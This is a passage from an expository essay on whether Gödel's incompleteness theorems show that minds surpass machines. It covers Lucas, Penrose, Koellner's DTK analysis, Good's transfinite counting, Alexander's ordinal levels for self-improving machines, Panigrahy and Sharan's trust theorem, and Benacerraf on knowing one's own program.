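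The conclusion holds only if the mind can establish that F is correct. There may be a system that proves exactly what the mind can prove, but whose correctness the mind can never establish. Gödel described this case as a mind equivalent to a finite machine that could not completely understand its own functioning. He added that such a mind would mistake its inability to understand itself for boundlessness. It could go beyond any formal system it recognised as correct by asserting that system's consistency, so it would seem inexhaustible to itself, but it would never recognise as correct the one system that contained all its results.

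In such a case, however, there would be truths the mind could never prove. Suppose K coincides with the theorems of some F. Everything in K is true, so F is sound, and by the first incompleteness theorem there is a true sentence φ that F does not prove. Then φ is not in K, and neither is ¬φ, because it is false, so no proof that a human mind could conceive would settle φ. Gödel therefore concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems about whole-number solutions of equations, or both.

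Gödel thought that both alternatives counted against materialism. If the mind surpasses every machine, it apparently cannot be reduced to the brain, which looks like a machine with finitely many parts. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematics is apparently not our own creation, because a creator would know all the properties of what he made. Gödel himself believed that minds surpass machines and that no arithmetical problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he claimed to have established only that at least one of the two alternatives is true.

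Koellner examines whether the disjunction really is a theorem, as Gödel said. He takes Peano arithmetic, adds "it is provable by the idealised mind that" as an operator, and adds Tarski's principles of truth for sentences that do not contain the word "true". He assumes that the mind can prove every truth of logic and whatever follows by inference from what it can prove, that everything it can prove is true, and that whenever it can prove something, it can prove that it can. These assumptions are very generous, since most truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants them deliberately, because if even a mind like this cannot be shown to surpass every machine, weaker assumptions will not help Lucas.

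This theory proves Gödel's disjunction. It also proves that there is no particular machine that the mind can know it matches. But William Reinhardt showed that the theory is consistent with the claim that the mind matches some machine, so mechanism cannot be refuted from these principles. Koellner finds no other assumptions in what Lucas and the early Penrose wrote. He suspects that their argument looked convincing because of a small logical slip, inferring "there is no machine that I am" from "there is no machine that I can know myself to be."

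### Penrose and "suppose I am F"

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts that he also drew conclusions about physics from it, including that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. In its simpler form, the argument concludes that mathematicians do not discover truths by an algorithm that they can know to be sound. This is Gödel's conditional claim again, and a mechanist can accept it, because the algorithm may exist and be sound without anyone being able to know that it is sound.

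*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a more ingenious argument, which does not require anyone to look at F and recognise it as sound. Instead it derives the soundness of F from the supposition that F is oneself:

1. Suppose I am F, meaning that F captures everything I could ever establish. I take my own methods to be sound, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with "I am F" as an additional axiom. On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
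3. By Gödel's theorem, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now established that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If I am F, then F proves this conditional.
5. But F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which contradicts step 3. So I am not F.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from taking one's own methods to be sound, whether or not one is a machine. Suppose a reasoner is certain that its beliefs are consistent, and consider a sentence D equivalent to "I do not believe D". The reasoner argues: "If I believed D, I would notice that I believed it. But D implies that I don't, so I would have contradictory beliefs. My beliefs are consistent, so I do not believe D." That conclusion is equivalent to D, so the reasoner now believes D, notices that it does, and has contradicted itself. The derivation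 never assumes that the reasoner is F or any other machine, so a mind with no program would run into the same contradiction. Penrose should therefore give up the certainty of being sound, and can keep the supposition "I am F".

Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, found technical errors in the book's treatment of Gödel's theorems. Stewart Shapiro traced the difficulty to the notion of truth. Step 2 applies "sound" to a system with the axiom "I am F", which is a statement about what I can know. The argument therefore seems to need notions of truth and knowledge that apply to every sentence, including sentences about truth and knowledge. Such unrestricted notions are inconsistent on their own. According to Shapiro, the usual restrictions on them either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or add assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

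Since the 1970s, however, logicians have developed consistent theories in which "true" applies to some sentences that themselves contain "true". Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests Penrose's argument in such a theory, called DTK. It extends a theory of Feferman's in which some sentences are determinate, meaning definitely true or definitely false. All sentences of arithmetic are determinate, but a sentence that asserts its own falsity is not. In DTK, we can infer "φ is true" from φ only when φ is determinate. Similarly, if we prove φ, we must also prove that φ is determinate before we can conclude that the mind can know φ.

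DTK is consistent and proves Gödel's disjunction, but Penrose's argument fails in it. Corradini and Galvan (2022) explain in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* that Koellner objects to two steps that infer the truth and the knowability of sentences that are not determinate. They answer that both steps become legitimate if we read these sentences as being only about arithmetic, but concede that the argument remains partly inconclusive. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern finds that no consistent theory can formalise the argument straightforwardly. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that he considers pathological.

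For arithmetic, Koellner proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine, and that the same holds for the other half of the disjunction, that some problems are absolutely unsolvable. This remains true when he strengthens the principles about what the mind can prove, and he expects, though he has not proved, that no plausible change in the theory of truth would settle either half. He suspects that both halves may be absolutely undecidable, unless they are too indefinite to have an answer. Anyone who wants to refute mechanism from Gödel's theorems now has to say which new principle about minds they are adding.

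### A system that people trust

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (published in 2026), Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) add a premise about an AI system and its users, without claiming that minds are not machines. They prove that an AI system cannot be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, under strict definitions of these terms.

The system receives a problem and either answers it or outputs "don't know". It is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer; if it makes random choices, its chance of giving one must be zero. People trust the system if they assume it is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests, or some other reason. The system has human-level reasoning if it has a nonzero chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

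The problems in the main proof are programs. A program is well-behaved if it halts on every input, and an AI system A has to judge whether a given program is well-behaved. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a "Gödel program" for A. Its input is a program P together with a trace, which is a step-by-step record of a run of A, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Check whether the trace is a correct record of A judging P. If it is not, halt.
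2. Check whether A's verdict in the trace is "well-behaved". If it is not, halt.
3. Otherwise run P on this same input, the pair of P and the trace, and return something different from what P returns.

According to one lemma, the Gödel program is well-behaved if A is accurate. The two checks always finish, and the program reaches step 3 only if A has judged P to be well-behaved. If A is accurate, P then halts on every input, including this one, so the Gödel program halts too.

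The other lemma is that A never judges the Gödel program to be well-behaved. Suppose it did, and let the input be the Gödel program together with the trace of that judgement. Both checks succeed, so the Gödel program runs itself on the same input and returns something different from the result of that run, which is impossible for a deterministic program.

Panigrahy and Sharan state this lemma for every system, but it needs the assumption that A is accurate. A system that classifies every program as well-behaved also classifies its own Gödel program as well-behaved. On the input just described, that program keeps calling itself and never returns anything, so no contradiction arises. If A is accurate, then by the earlier lemma the Gödel program halts, and the contradiction does arise. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

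People who trust an accurate system A can therefore show that its Gödel program is well-behaved, while A can never output that conclusion. The same idea works for other properties of a program's behaviour, such as never entering a state designated as harmful. In that case, the program runs A to check whether the program itself has the property, then does the opposite of A's answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the requirement that the system never be wrong. They call a system calibrated if, whenever it has some chance p of answering "halts", the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They consider a calibrated system that always finishes its run, and a program that runs the system on the program's own code again and again, until it can tell whether p is above or below one half. If p seems to be above one half, the program loops forever.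 If p seems to be below, it halts. The test gives the right result at least 99 per cent of the time, which leaves these cases:

| The system's chance p of answering "halts" | The program's chance of halting | Is the system calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | no |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1, because the test rarely ends | no |
| above 0 and below 0.5 | at least 0.99 | no |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | it may be |

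So a calibrated system never answers "halts" about a program that almost certainly halts. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that it always answers "don't know", which is slightly more than they prove. Their definition still lets the system answer "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time, because a chance of 0.25 is close enough to the true chance, which is nearly zero.

How much these results mean for actual systems depends on the definitions. People again prove only that the Gödel program is well-behaved if A is accurate, and nothing in the construction stops a machine from proving this too. People get further only by assuming that A is accurate, and that assumption could be wrong. Someone who trusts the system that calls every program well-behaved can follow the same "proof" and wrongly conclude that its Gödel program always halts. If people trust A because of tests, their conclusion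 is no more certain than the test evidence.

A second machine that takes A's accuracy as an axiom can certify A's Gödel program, just as people who trust A can. If the second machine is accurate, it cannot certify its own Gödel program, but someone who trusts it can. The theorem thus separates what a system can certify from what outsiders who trust it can certify, whether or not those outsiders are human.

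People who trust themselves face the same limit if their judgements come from a program. Suppose a program A produces a woman's judgements about programs, and she has read A and knows that it is hers. She can write down A's Gödel program. If she assumes that she is accurate, she will conclude that the Gödel program is well-behaved and say so, and then by the second lemma she is not accurate. An accurate person therefore cannot know her own program, trust herself, and also draw this conclusion. People never meet this limit in practice because nobody has a listing of their own program. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and their proof does not support that claim.

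Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is unusually demanding, since a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. They defend it by comparison with chess. If most players could solve certain positions and a supposedly human-level system struggled with them, we would say that the system lacked something. But the Gödel program contains A's own code and is built only to defeat A, so failing on it reveals much less than failing on an ordinary chess position. The definition is also lenient about random guessing. A system that gives every possible answer with some tiny probability counts as human-level, although it is useless and inaccurate. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system limited in this way could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

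### What a successful argument would show about superintelligence

Even if Lucas or Penrose had succeeded, a machine that could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence could still be far better than every human at number theory and at designing machines, the activity on which Good's intelligence explosion depends. Lucas says he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He grants that machines are superior in some respects, and he calls the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". Someone who took Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine literally could still deny that any machine meets it, by counting "recognising that this machine's Gödel sentence is true" as an intellectual activity.

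Good compares his machine with actual people, while Koellner considers an idealised mind that knows every truth of logic. An actual person who wanted to outdo a superintelligent machine would need to obtain its program, construct the Gödel sentence from it, and have grounds for believing that the system was consistent. If the program were too long to read in a lifetime, the person could not construct the sentence.

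Lucas leaves room for artificial minds. He allows that a complicated enough construction of valves and relays might start to do intelligent things nobody had programmed into it. He would then say its makers had created a mind, and he would no longer call it a machine, because its behaviour would not follow from the operation of its parts. So on his view, the argument, if successful, would show that an artificial mind cannot work by a fixed program, but it would not limit how intelligent such a mind could be.

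Corradini and Galvan (2024), in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*, make the distinction between difference and superiority precise. They prove in DTK that any formal system differs from the human mind in at least one of three ways: the mind knows something outside arithmetic that the system does not prove, the mind knows something in arithmetic that the system does not prove, or the system proves something in arithmetic that the mind cannot know. In the third case, the machine surpasses people in mathematics, and Corradini and Galvan argue that people could never know it to be consistent.

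As stated, this is too strong, because their proof assumes that a consistent system proves only truths. PA* is a counterexample. We can know that PA* is consistent, yet it proves the false sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which nobody can know. The argument does work for universal sentences. If a system with enough arithmetic proves a false universal sentence, it also proves that a counterexample exists, so it is inconsistent. Anyone who knew that a machine's system was consistent, and saw it prove a universal sentence, would therefore know that the sentence was true. So if a machine proves a universal sentence that no human could ever know to be true, no human could ever know that the machine is consistent. People might still rely on the machine because nobody had ever found an error in it, but this would be trust in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense, an assumption that the users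 make and cannot prove.

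## Extending a machine by its own Gödel sentences

When a mechanist adds the missing Gödel sentence to a machine, Lucas answers with the Gödel sentence of the enlarged machine. I. J. Good, who described the ultraintelligent machine in 1965, objected that a computer can do the same. He first replied to Lucas that year in *New Scientist*, but made a mistake, and argued the case again in 1967.

Good's *Human and Machine Logic* (reprinted in 2003) notes that Gödel's construction is a mechanical procedure. A program C can take the axioms and rules of any system with enough arithmetic and write down its Gödel sentence. Good thinks it means little for a person to print the sentence that a machine misses, because a second computer running C could do the same. The first computer could also run C on its own system and add the result to its axioms. The extended system has a new Gödel sentence, so the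 computer must run C again, and the contest becomes a question of how far each side can count.

### Past the finite stages

Let F(0) be the original system, and let F(n+1) be F(n) with the Gödel sentence of F(n) as a further axiom. Adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence can make it inconsistent, contrary to what Good writes. PA*, for example, is consistent but proves the negation of its own Gödel sentence. The construction preserves consistency if F(0) is sound. The Gödel sentence of F(0) is then true, so F(1) is sound too, and the same argument applies at every later stage.

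A single program can list the theorems of all these systems. It runs F(0) for one step, then F(0) and F(1) for one step each, then F(0), F(1) and F(2) for one step each, and so on, so that every system eventually runs for any given number of steps. The combined system, F(ω), contains every F(n). Because a program lists its theorems, F(ω) is also a formal system, and it has a Gödel sentence that no earlier stage proves. Adding this sentence gives F(ω+1), repeating the process gives F(ω+2), and combining all of these systems gives F(ω·2).

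The labels are ordinals. We can reach a new ordinal by adding one to an ordinal we already have, or by taking the first ordinal after an endless increasing sequence. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω. We can picture ω+1 as the list 1, 2, 3, …, 0, in which 0 comes after all the other natural numbers. The ordinals ω, ω·2, ω·3, … lead to ω², the powers ω, ω², ω³, … lead to ω^ω, and the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … lead to ε₀, the ordinal in Gentzen's consistency proof. Counting down from any ordinal always ends. For example, the first step down from ω leads to some finite number, perhaps a billion, and at most a billion steps then remain.

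In 1965, Good mistakenly thought that a computer or a person with finite internal storage could not reach some of these ordinals. Alan Tritter pointed out the error. Claude Shannon had shown that a universal computer needs only one bit of internal storage if it has an unlimited tape to write on. Such a machine would be intolerably slow, but it could in principle reach any ordinal that a larger one could.

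### Programs as names for ordinals

To continue past the finite stages, a machine needs a finite name for each ordinal it uses. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) simplifies a naming system that Stephen Kleene devised in the 1930s. In Alexander's version, the names, called notations, are computer programs. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and it names the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal its outputs name.

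| What the program does | The ordinal it names |
|---|---|
| stops without printing anything | 0 |
| prints the program for 0 and stops | 1 |
| prints the program for 1 and stops | 2 |
| prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever | ω |
| prints the program for ω and stops | ω+1 |
| prints the programs for ω, ω+1, ω+2 and so on forever | ω·2 |

The definition builds up from the program that prints nothing, so it is not circular, even though it looks that way. A program that prints only its own text would satisfy the rule whether or not we counted it as a notation, so Alexander excludes such programs by taking the smallest set that obeys the rule.

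No program can print all the notations and nothing else. If p were such a program, all its outputs would be notations, so p would be one too. It would therefore have to print itself, so the ordinal it names would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

The same reasoning applies to any program p that prints only correct notations, even if it leaves some out. Such a program is itself a correct notation for an ordinal greater than any on its list. We could write a better program that also prints p, but that program would also be a notation for an ordinal beyond its own list. So every mechanical method of counting that never makes a mistake stops short of some ordinal that has a notation.

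Good called transfinite counting "creative", but believed that a well-written program could go as far as any person. If someone describes how to improve a program, a programmer can add that method to it, and someone who cannot describe the improvement has not made a case. This argument answers an opponent who has a definite method, but Good did not prove that people can't recognise ordinal notations without following any method.

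### What Turing and Feferman proved

Turing studied these sequences of systems in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Because a system proves that its Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own consistency, we can add consistency statements in place of Gödel sentences. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains that the ordinal alone does not determine the system at stage ω+1. To write "F(ω) is consistent" in arithmetic, we must choose a description of F(ω), and there are many. Two programs may list the same axioms even though arithmetic cannot prove that they do, and the consistency statements based on them may then differ in strength.

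For each program p, let F(p) consist of Peano arithmetic and, for every program q that p prints, the axioms of F(q) and the sentence "F(q) is consistent". Turing's completeness theorem states that for every true universal sentence there is a notation for ω+1 whose system proves it. It seems, then, that we could prove Goldbach's conjecture, if it is true, just by adding consistency statements.

The proof hides the sentence in the notation. Take a true sentence "all numbers have property P", and write a program w that prints the notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on, testing one more number for P after each. If w ever finds a number without P, it prints the program "print w". (A program can be written so that it has access to its own text.) Since the sentence is true, w never finds such a number, so w is a notation for ω and "print w" is a notation for ω+1. The system F(print w) can now prove the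 sentence:

1. Suppose some number lacks P. Then w eventually prints "print w".
2. So F(w) contains the axioms of F(print w), including "F(w) is consistent".
3. So F(w) proves its own consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, F(w) is inconsistent.
4. But "F(w) is consistent" is an axiom here. So every number has P.

This argument depends entirely on whether w is a notation for ω, not on the consistency statements for the finite stages. The program w is such a notation only if all numbers have P. If some number lacks P, then w prints "print w", which prints w, and neither program names an ordinal. To prove Goldbach's conjecture this way, one must know that it is true before knowing that the notation is correct. Turing saw this himself, and Walsh quotes his remark that the theorem "as usual is of no value". Turing's example was Fermat's last theorem, which was then unproved.

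No single notation works for all true universal sentences, because the system it defines would be a consistent formal system that proves every one of them, and no program can list them all.

Turing also conjectured that sentences of arithmetic more complicated than universal ones could be proved in a similar way, by adding the reflection principle at each stage. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount how Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 and then showed that a stronger principle makes it true. The ordinary reflection principle applies to one sentence at a time. Uniform reflection applies to a formula φ(x) and all numbers at once:

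for every number x, if the system proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Uniform reflection matters when a system proves φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each by a separate proof, but does not prove "for every x, φ(x)". If arithmetic can show that all these proofs exist, uniform reflection supplies the general statement. Feferman proved that adding uniform reflection repeatedly along a suitable ordinal notation yields every true sentence of arithmetic.

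Feferman's proof is notoriously difficult, and Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler one. For any arithmetical sentence A, they construct a computable ordering of numbers that has no endless descending sequence exactly when A is true. Roughly, the elements of the ordering are finite pieces of a possible refutation of A, and an endless descending sequence would assemble them into a complete refutation. Adding uniform reflection along this ordering gives a theory that proves induction along it is valid, and A follows. Here too, knowing that the ordering represents an ordinal amounts to knowing that A is true.

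The ordinals needed are surprisingly small. Suppose a true sentence consists of 2n+1 alternating blocks of "for all" and "there is", starting with "for all", followed by a checkable relation. Pakhomov and colleagues show that it can be proved using some notation in Kleene's system for an ordinal no greater than ω^(n+1)+1. For n = 0 this is Turing's ω+1. Since every arithmetical sentence can be written in this form for some n, every true one has a proof at some stage below ω^ω. The number of stages a sentence needs is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty. The number of stages does reflect a theory's strength if we use only the natural notations that mathematicians usually choose, but, as Walsh explains, nobody has a precise definition of "natural".

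### Lucas's rejoinder

Lucas answered Good in *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder* (Lucas, reprinted in 2003). He agreed that if the two sides are trying to outdo each other, they draw, because each can always answer the other's last move. But he said he had proposed a matching game, in which the mechanist has to name one machine as a particular person's equal. A second machine that can produce the missing sentence does not help the mechanist, because it is not the machine he named. Lucas called his argument a "schema of refutation", to be applied to each machine a mechanist names.

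This answers Good's point about the second computer, but Lucas still has to know that the specified machine is consistent. If the mechanist specifies F(w), with Goldbach's conjecture as the hidden sentence, Lucas must settle the conjecture to know that F(w) is consistent, just as he would have to settle the Riemann hypothesis for a machine that has it as an axiom.

The philosopher David Lewis raised a related objection in 1969. He described a "Lucas arithmetic", which extends Peano arithmetic with a rule for inferring, from any set of sentences S, a sentence stating that S is consistent. Lewis granted that this arithmetic is true and that no machine can produce all of it, but he saw no reason to think that Lucas could in general tell which sentences belong to it. In his reply, *Lucas against Mechanism* (reprinted 2003), Lucas conceded that no mind can produce all of Lucas arithmetic, and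 even that some machine could copy everything he would actually do in his finite life. But he maintained that for any given machine he needs only one theorem that he can see to be true and the machine cannot prove.

Whether he can see it depends on what Lewis's rule accepts as a description of S. Suppose it accepts any correct description. We can describe the axioms of Peano arithmetic as "the usual axioms, and also 0=1 if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample". If the conjecture is true, this description is correct, and the statement that the axioms so described are consistent implies the conjecture. The same works for any true universal sentence, so Lucas arithmetic would contain all of them, and nobody has shown that people can recognise them all. If the rule instead accepts only descriptions that a program can recognise as suitable, a program can list everything that follows from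 the rule. To avoid this, Lucas would have to say that people recognise the suitable descriptions without following any rule. He did believe this, since he held that drawing valid inferences without a definite rule is a mark of rational beings, but it does not follow from Gödel's theorem.

Good published another short note, *Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring*, in 1969. The title fits his 1967 conclusion that anyone who wants to show that minds surpass machines must argue from transfinite counting.

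### Measuring a machine by the ordinals it knows

Alexander uses the contest to assign each machine a level. He considers idealised machines whose knowledge is recursively enumerable, true and closed under logic. Ordinal notations are programs, and a machine knows a notation if it knows that the program is one. The machine's level is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation. A machine that knows a notation for every finite ordinal and for no infinite one has level ω. Every machine's level has a notation, because a program can list the notations the machine knows, and that program is itself a notation for the level. Logicians measure the strength of formal theories in a similar way, and Peano arithmetic corresponds to ε₀.

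In Alexander's view, naming large ordinals takes pattern recognition, creativity and generalisation. Anyone can continue from ω+1 to ω+2 and ω+3, but to reach ω·2 one has to notice the pattern and write a program that completes it. The same happens at ω² and ε₀, each time with a pattern made up of earlier patterns. He conjectures that each jump requires more intelligence than the last.

He also argues that ordinals can describe relations between machines that ordinary numbers cannot. One example is a machine that spends eternity designing other machines, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than itself. If "significantly more intelligent" means at least one point higher, ordinary numbers cannot describe this case, because the designs would eventually pass any fixed score. With ordinals, the designs could have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on while the designer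 has level ω.

### Why a lone parent outranks its child

Alexander uses the measure to argue that a machine which designs another by itself, and knows enough about it, produces one of a lower level. Suppose machine A knows a program that lists what machine B knows, and also knows that everything B knows is true. Alexander proves that A then has a higher level than B:

1. Let n be a program that prints exactly those programs that B knows to be notations. It exists because a program can list B's knowledge. Since A knows B's code, A knows that n prints exactly these programs.
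2. A knows that whatever B knows is true. So A knows that everything n prints is a notation.
3. A knows that a program is a notation if all its outputs are. So A knows that n is a notation.
4. The ordinal that n names is the smallest one greater than all those B can name, which is B's level by definition.
5. A's level is greater than every ordinal for which A knows a notation. So A's level is greater than B's.

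Because a descending sequence of ordinals always ends, there is no endless series of machines in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next. This holds even if one rejects the ordinal level as a measure of intelligence, because it concerns only what the machines know. The theorem also implies that no such machine can know both its own code and its own truthfulness, because it would then need a level higher than its own.

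*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander 2020) compares the result with Darwin's proposed law of nature that no organism fertilises itself for endless generations without occasionally crossing with another individual. In the machine version, a parent that builds a child alone knows the child's code. If it also knows that the child is truthful, the child has a lower level than the parent, so a line of such parents must end. The theorem also covers a machine that rewrites itself, if we treat the new version as the child. Choosing the child's design at random does not avoid this limit, because a parent that doesn't know which of several designs will be chosen can know that the child is truthful only if it knows that all of those designs are truthful.

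Two parents can avoid the limit if each writes part of the child's code and keeps it secret from the other. Neither then knows the whole code, though each may trust the other and therefore the child. But if a single machine built both parents and could work out the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's level must still be below that machine's.

The theorem holds even when a child takes too much computation for its parent to simulate, because the proof requires the parent only to reason about the child's code, not to run it. A machine that prints an exact copy of itself does not refute the theorem, because it knows the copy's code but cannot also know that the copy is truthful.

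### Does the level track intelligence?

Alexander concluded in 2019 that his results cast doubt on an intelligence explosion without ruling it out. How much doubt they cast depends partly on whether a higher level means a more intelligent machine. He acknowledges in the later paper that a child may be faster than its parent and better at solving problems, and suggests calling the level a "mathematical-knowledge-level" if readers object to "intelligence".

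The level measures what a machine would eventually know given unlimited time. Two machines with the same axioms have the same level even if one takes a second to find a proof and the other takes a billion years. The faster machine would be far more capable of designing a bridge or curing a disease.

A machine can also reach a higher level without creativity. Alexander gives the example of a machine that knows ε₀ is an ordinal because it trusts the mathematics professor who told it so. Similarly, a mediocre machine that learned one true sentence about a huge ordinal from a reliable source could outrank a brilliant machine that had never learned it.

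Learning from others also weakens the application to parents and children, since a child may learn things its parent never knew. Alexander answers that the child has made only finitely many observations at any given time, and that we can tell the parent about them. But the parent then has new information too, so the comparison is no longer with the machine that built the child. The updated parent would also need to know that everything the child had concluded from these observations was true, which is much harder than knowing this about a program it wrote itself.

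A lone parent can even build a higher-level child and know the child's whole code, as long as it does not know that the child is truthful. Suppose the parent knows its own program but not its own truthfulness, like the machine Alexander constructed in 2013. It can write the program p that prints every notation the parent knows. Since the parent's knowledge is true, p is a notation, and the ordinal it names is the parent's level. The parent does not know that p is a notation, because the parent's level would then be greater than itself. But it can still build a child that has all the parent's knowledge plus the axiom "p is a notation". The child is truthful and has a higher level than its parent. This repeats the step from F to F plus its Gödel sentence, and a parent that takes it must accept an axiom it cannot justify from what it knows.

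Alexander's theorem thus limits only parents that must know their children are truthful. It doesn't apply to a parent that relies on tests or on its past record, as human engineers do. Even parents that must know may have a great many generations of descendants before they reach the limit. The theorem allows a parent at level ω to have a child at level one million, followed by hundreds of thousands of further generations, each faster than the one before. Whether a machine that requires proof before it trusts its successor could still improve itself is a separate problem.

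### Chalmers, Bringsjord and classes of machines

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), David Chalmers makes the case for an intelligence explosion. He argues that there will be human-level AI, that it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to AI that exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The last step relies on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this continues to hold, each generation can design one that exceeds it by a similar proportion.

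In *Belief in the Singularity Is Logically Brittle* (2012), Selmer Bringsjord objected to Chalmers's series on the basis of computability theory. Theorists sort machines into classes by what they can compute. A machine with a fixed finite memory can compute less than a Turing machine, which can compute less than an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. A machine in one class cannot create a machine in a higher one. For Turing machines this is easy to see, because any program written by a program can still compute only what programs can compute. If machines more intelligent than people had to belong to a higher class than the machines that designed them, Chalmers's series could not begin.

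The objection therefore needs the premise that greater intelligence requires a higher class, and chess counts against that premise. A weak chess program and one that beats the world champion are both ordinary programs. Chess is also a finite game, so a table of best moves would play it perfectly without the full power of a Turing machine, though the table would be far too large to build. The stronger program is stronger because it finds good moves in the time available.

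Better search has the same effect in mathematics. Take two programs that look for proofs in Lean. The first tries all finite sequences of symbols in order. The second alternates between steps of that search and steps guided by a trained model, so it eventually finds every proof the first would. Given unlimited time and memory, both find the same theorems, so they belong to the same class, and their theorems form the same formal system. But only the second has any chance of solving an Olympiad problem within a human lifetime.

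More speed also leaves the class unchanged, because a processor a million times faster computes the same functions sooner. Adding any finite amount of data leaves it unchanged too, since we could have written the data into the program. But data can greatly change what a machine knows, and can even raise the machine's ordinal level, as in the example of the professor. If programs can simulate both human and mouse brains, the difference between people and mice, which Chalmers uses as his measure, does not involve a higher class either.

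A machine's class also depends on what we count as its answer. If we count the answer that a trial-and-error machine finally settles on, an ordinary program can write a machine that solves the halting problem.

Rejecting Bringsjord's premise does not establish the proportionality thesis. Each improvement may be harder than the last, so that a designer twice as capable produces a successor only slightly better than itself. How quickly the difficulty grows is an empirical question about search, hardware and data, and two designers of the same class and ordinal level may differ greatly in how well they overcome it.

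## Whether a machine can know its own program

A program can hold a complete description of itself without an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. Programs that reproduce their whole text are short and easy to write.

### Programs that use their own text

This program, in the language Python, prints exactly its own two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. (In the template, \n stands for a line break, and %% becomes a single %.) The program avoids an endless regress by storing only the template and using it twice, once as the text to print and once as the quotation that fills the gap. Gödel's diagonal lemma works the same way, by putting the numeral for a formula's code into the formula itself.

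Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, extends this from printing to any other task. Number all programs, and let f be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. The theorem says that some program e does exactly what f(e) does:

1. For each program x, let g(x) be the program "run x on the number x, read the output as a program, and run that program".
2. Let m be a program that, given x, outputs f(g(x)).
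3. Let e be g(m). Then e runs m on the number m, gets f(g(m)), which is f(e), and runs it.

Suppose we want a program that carries out some task on its own text. We let f turn any text t into the program "carry out the task on t", and the theorem supplies an e that carries out the task on e. A program can therefore count its own characters or search for proofs about itself. In *Von Neumann, Turing a Gödel*, Jurková and Zámečník (2023) identify in the work of all three men a code that lets a system's objects represent the system's own structure.

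The incompleteness theorems therefore do not stop a machine from having its complete source code. But the two-line program above only prints its source code, without any statement that the code is its own. When Gödel asked in 1972 about a machine that knows its own program, he meant more than having the text.

### Benacerraf's conclusion

Paul Benacerraf reached a negative answer in 1967 by reworking Lucas's argument. He considered everything he could prove. All of it is true, he assumed, so it is consistent, and this short argument is itself a proof of his consistency. He then supposed that there is a machine M, given by its program, that meets three conditions:

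- (a) He can prove that M's theorems include simple arithmetic.
- (b) He can prove that all of M's theorems follow from things he can prove.
- (c) M proves everything that follows from things he can prove.

By (b), he can prove that M is consistent, because he can prove that he is consistent. By (a), and because he has M's program, he can express this as the arithmetical sentence Con(M). By (c), M proves Con(M) too, so by the second incompleteness theorem M is inconsistent. But by (b), he is then inconsistent as well. So no machine meets all three conditions.

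Lucas would reject (c) and conclude that he can prove more than any machine. Benacerraf replied that (a) or (b) may fail instead. Benacerraf might be a Turing machine with a program too complicated for him to discover, in which case his own nature would prevent him from obeying Socrates' instruction to know himself. He also could not recognise a second machine running the same program as his duplicate, because the argument does not depend on M being Benacerraf himself.

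In the mailing-list discussion that included Hazen, Stewart Shapiro agreed that Benacerraf had exposed a hidden assumption in Lucas's argument, namely that if I am a machine, I can know which machine I am. Benacerraf's conclusion rests on another hidden assumption, that I can prove that whatever I can prove is true. Alexander finds some form of this assumption in all the usual proofs that a machine cannot know its own code.

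In an appendix, Benacerraf derived a contradiction from the assumption, using a sentence equivalent to "I cannot prove this sentence". As in Chalmers's reply to Penrose, the contradiction arises whether or not I am a machine. To find out what follows from being a machine, we need a way of talking about knowledge that avoids this paradox.

### Axioms for a knowing machine

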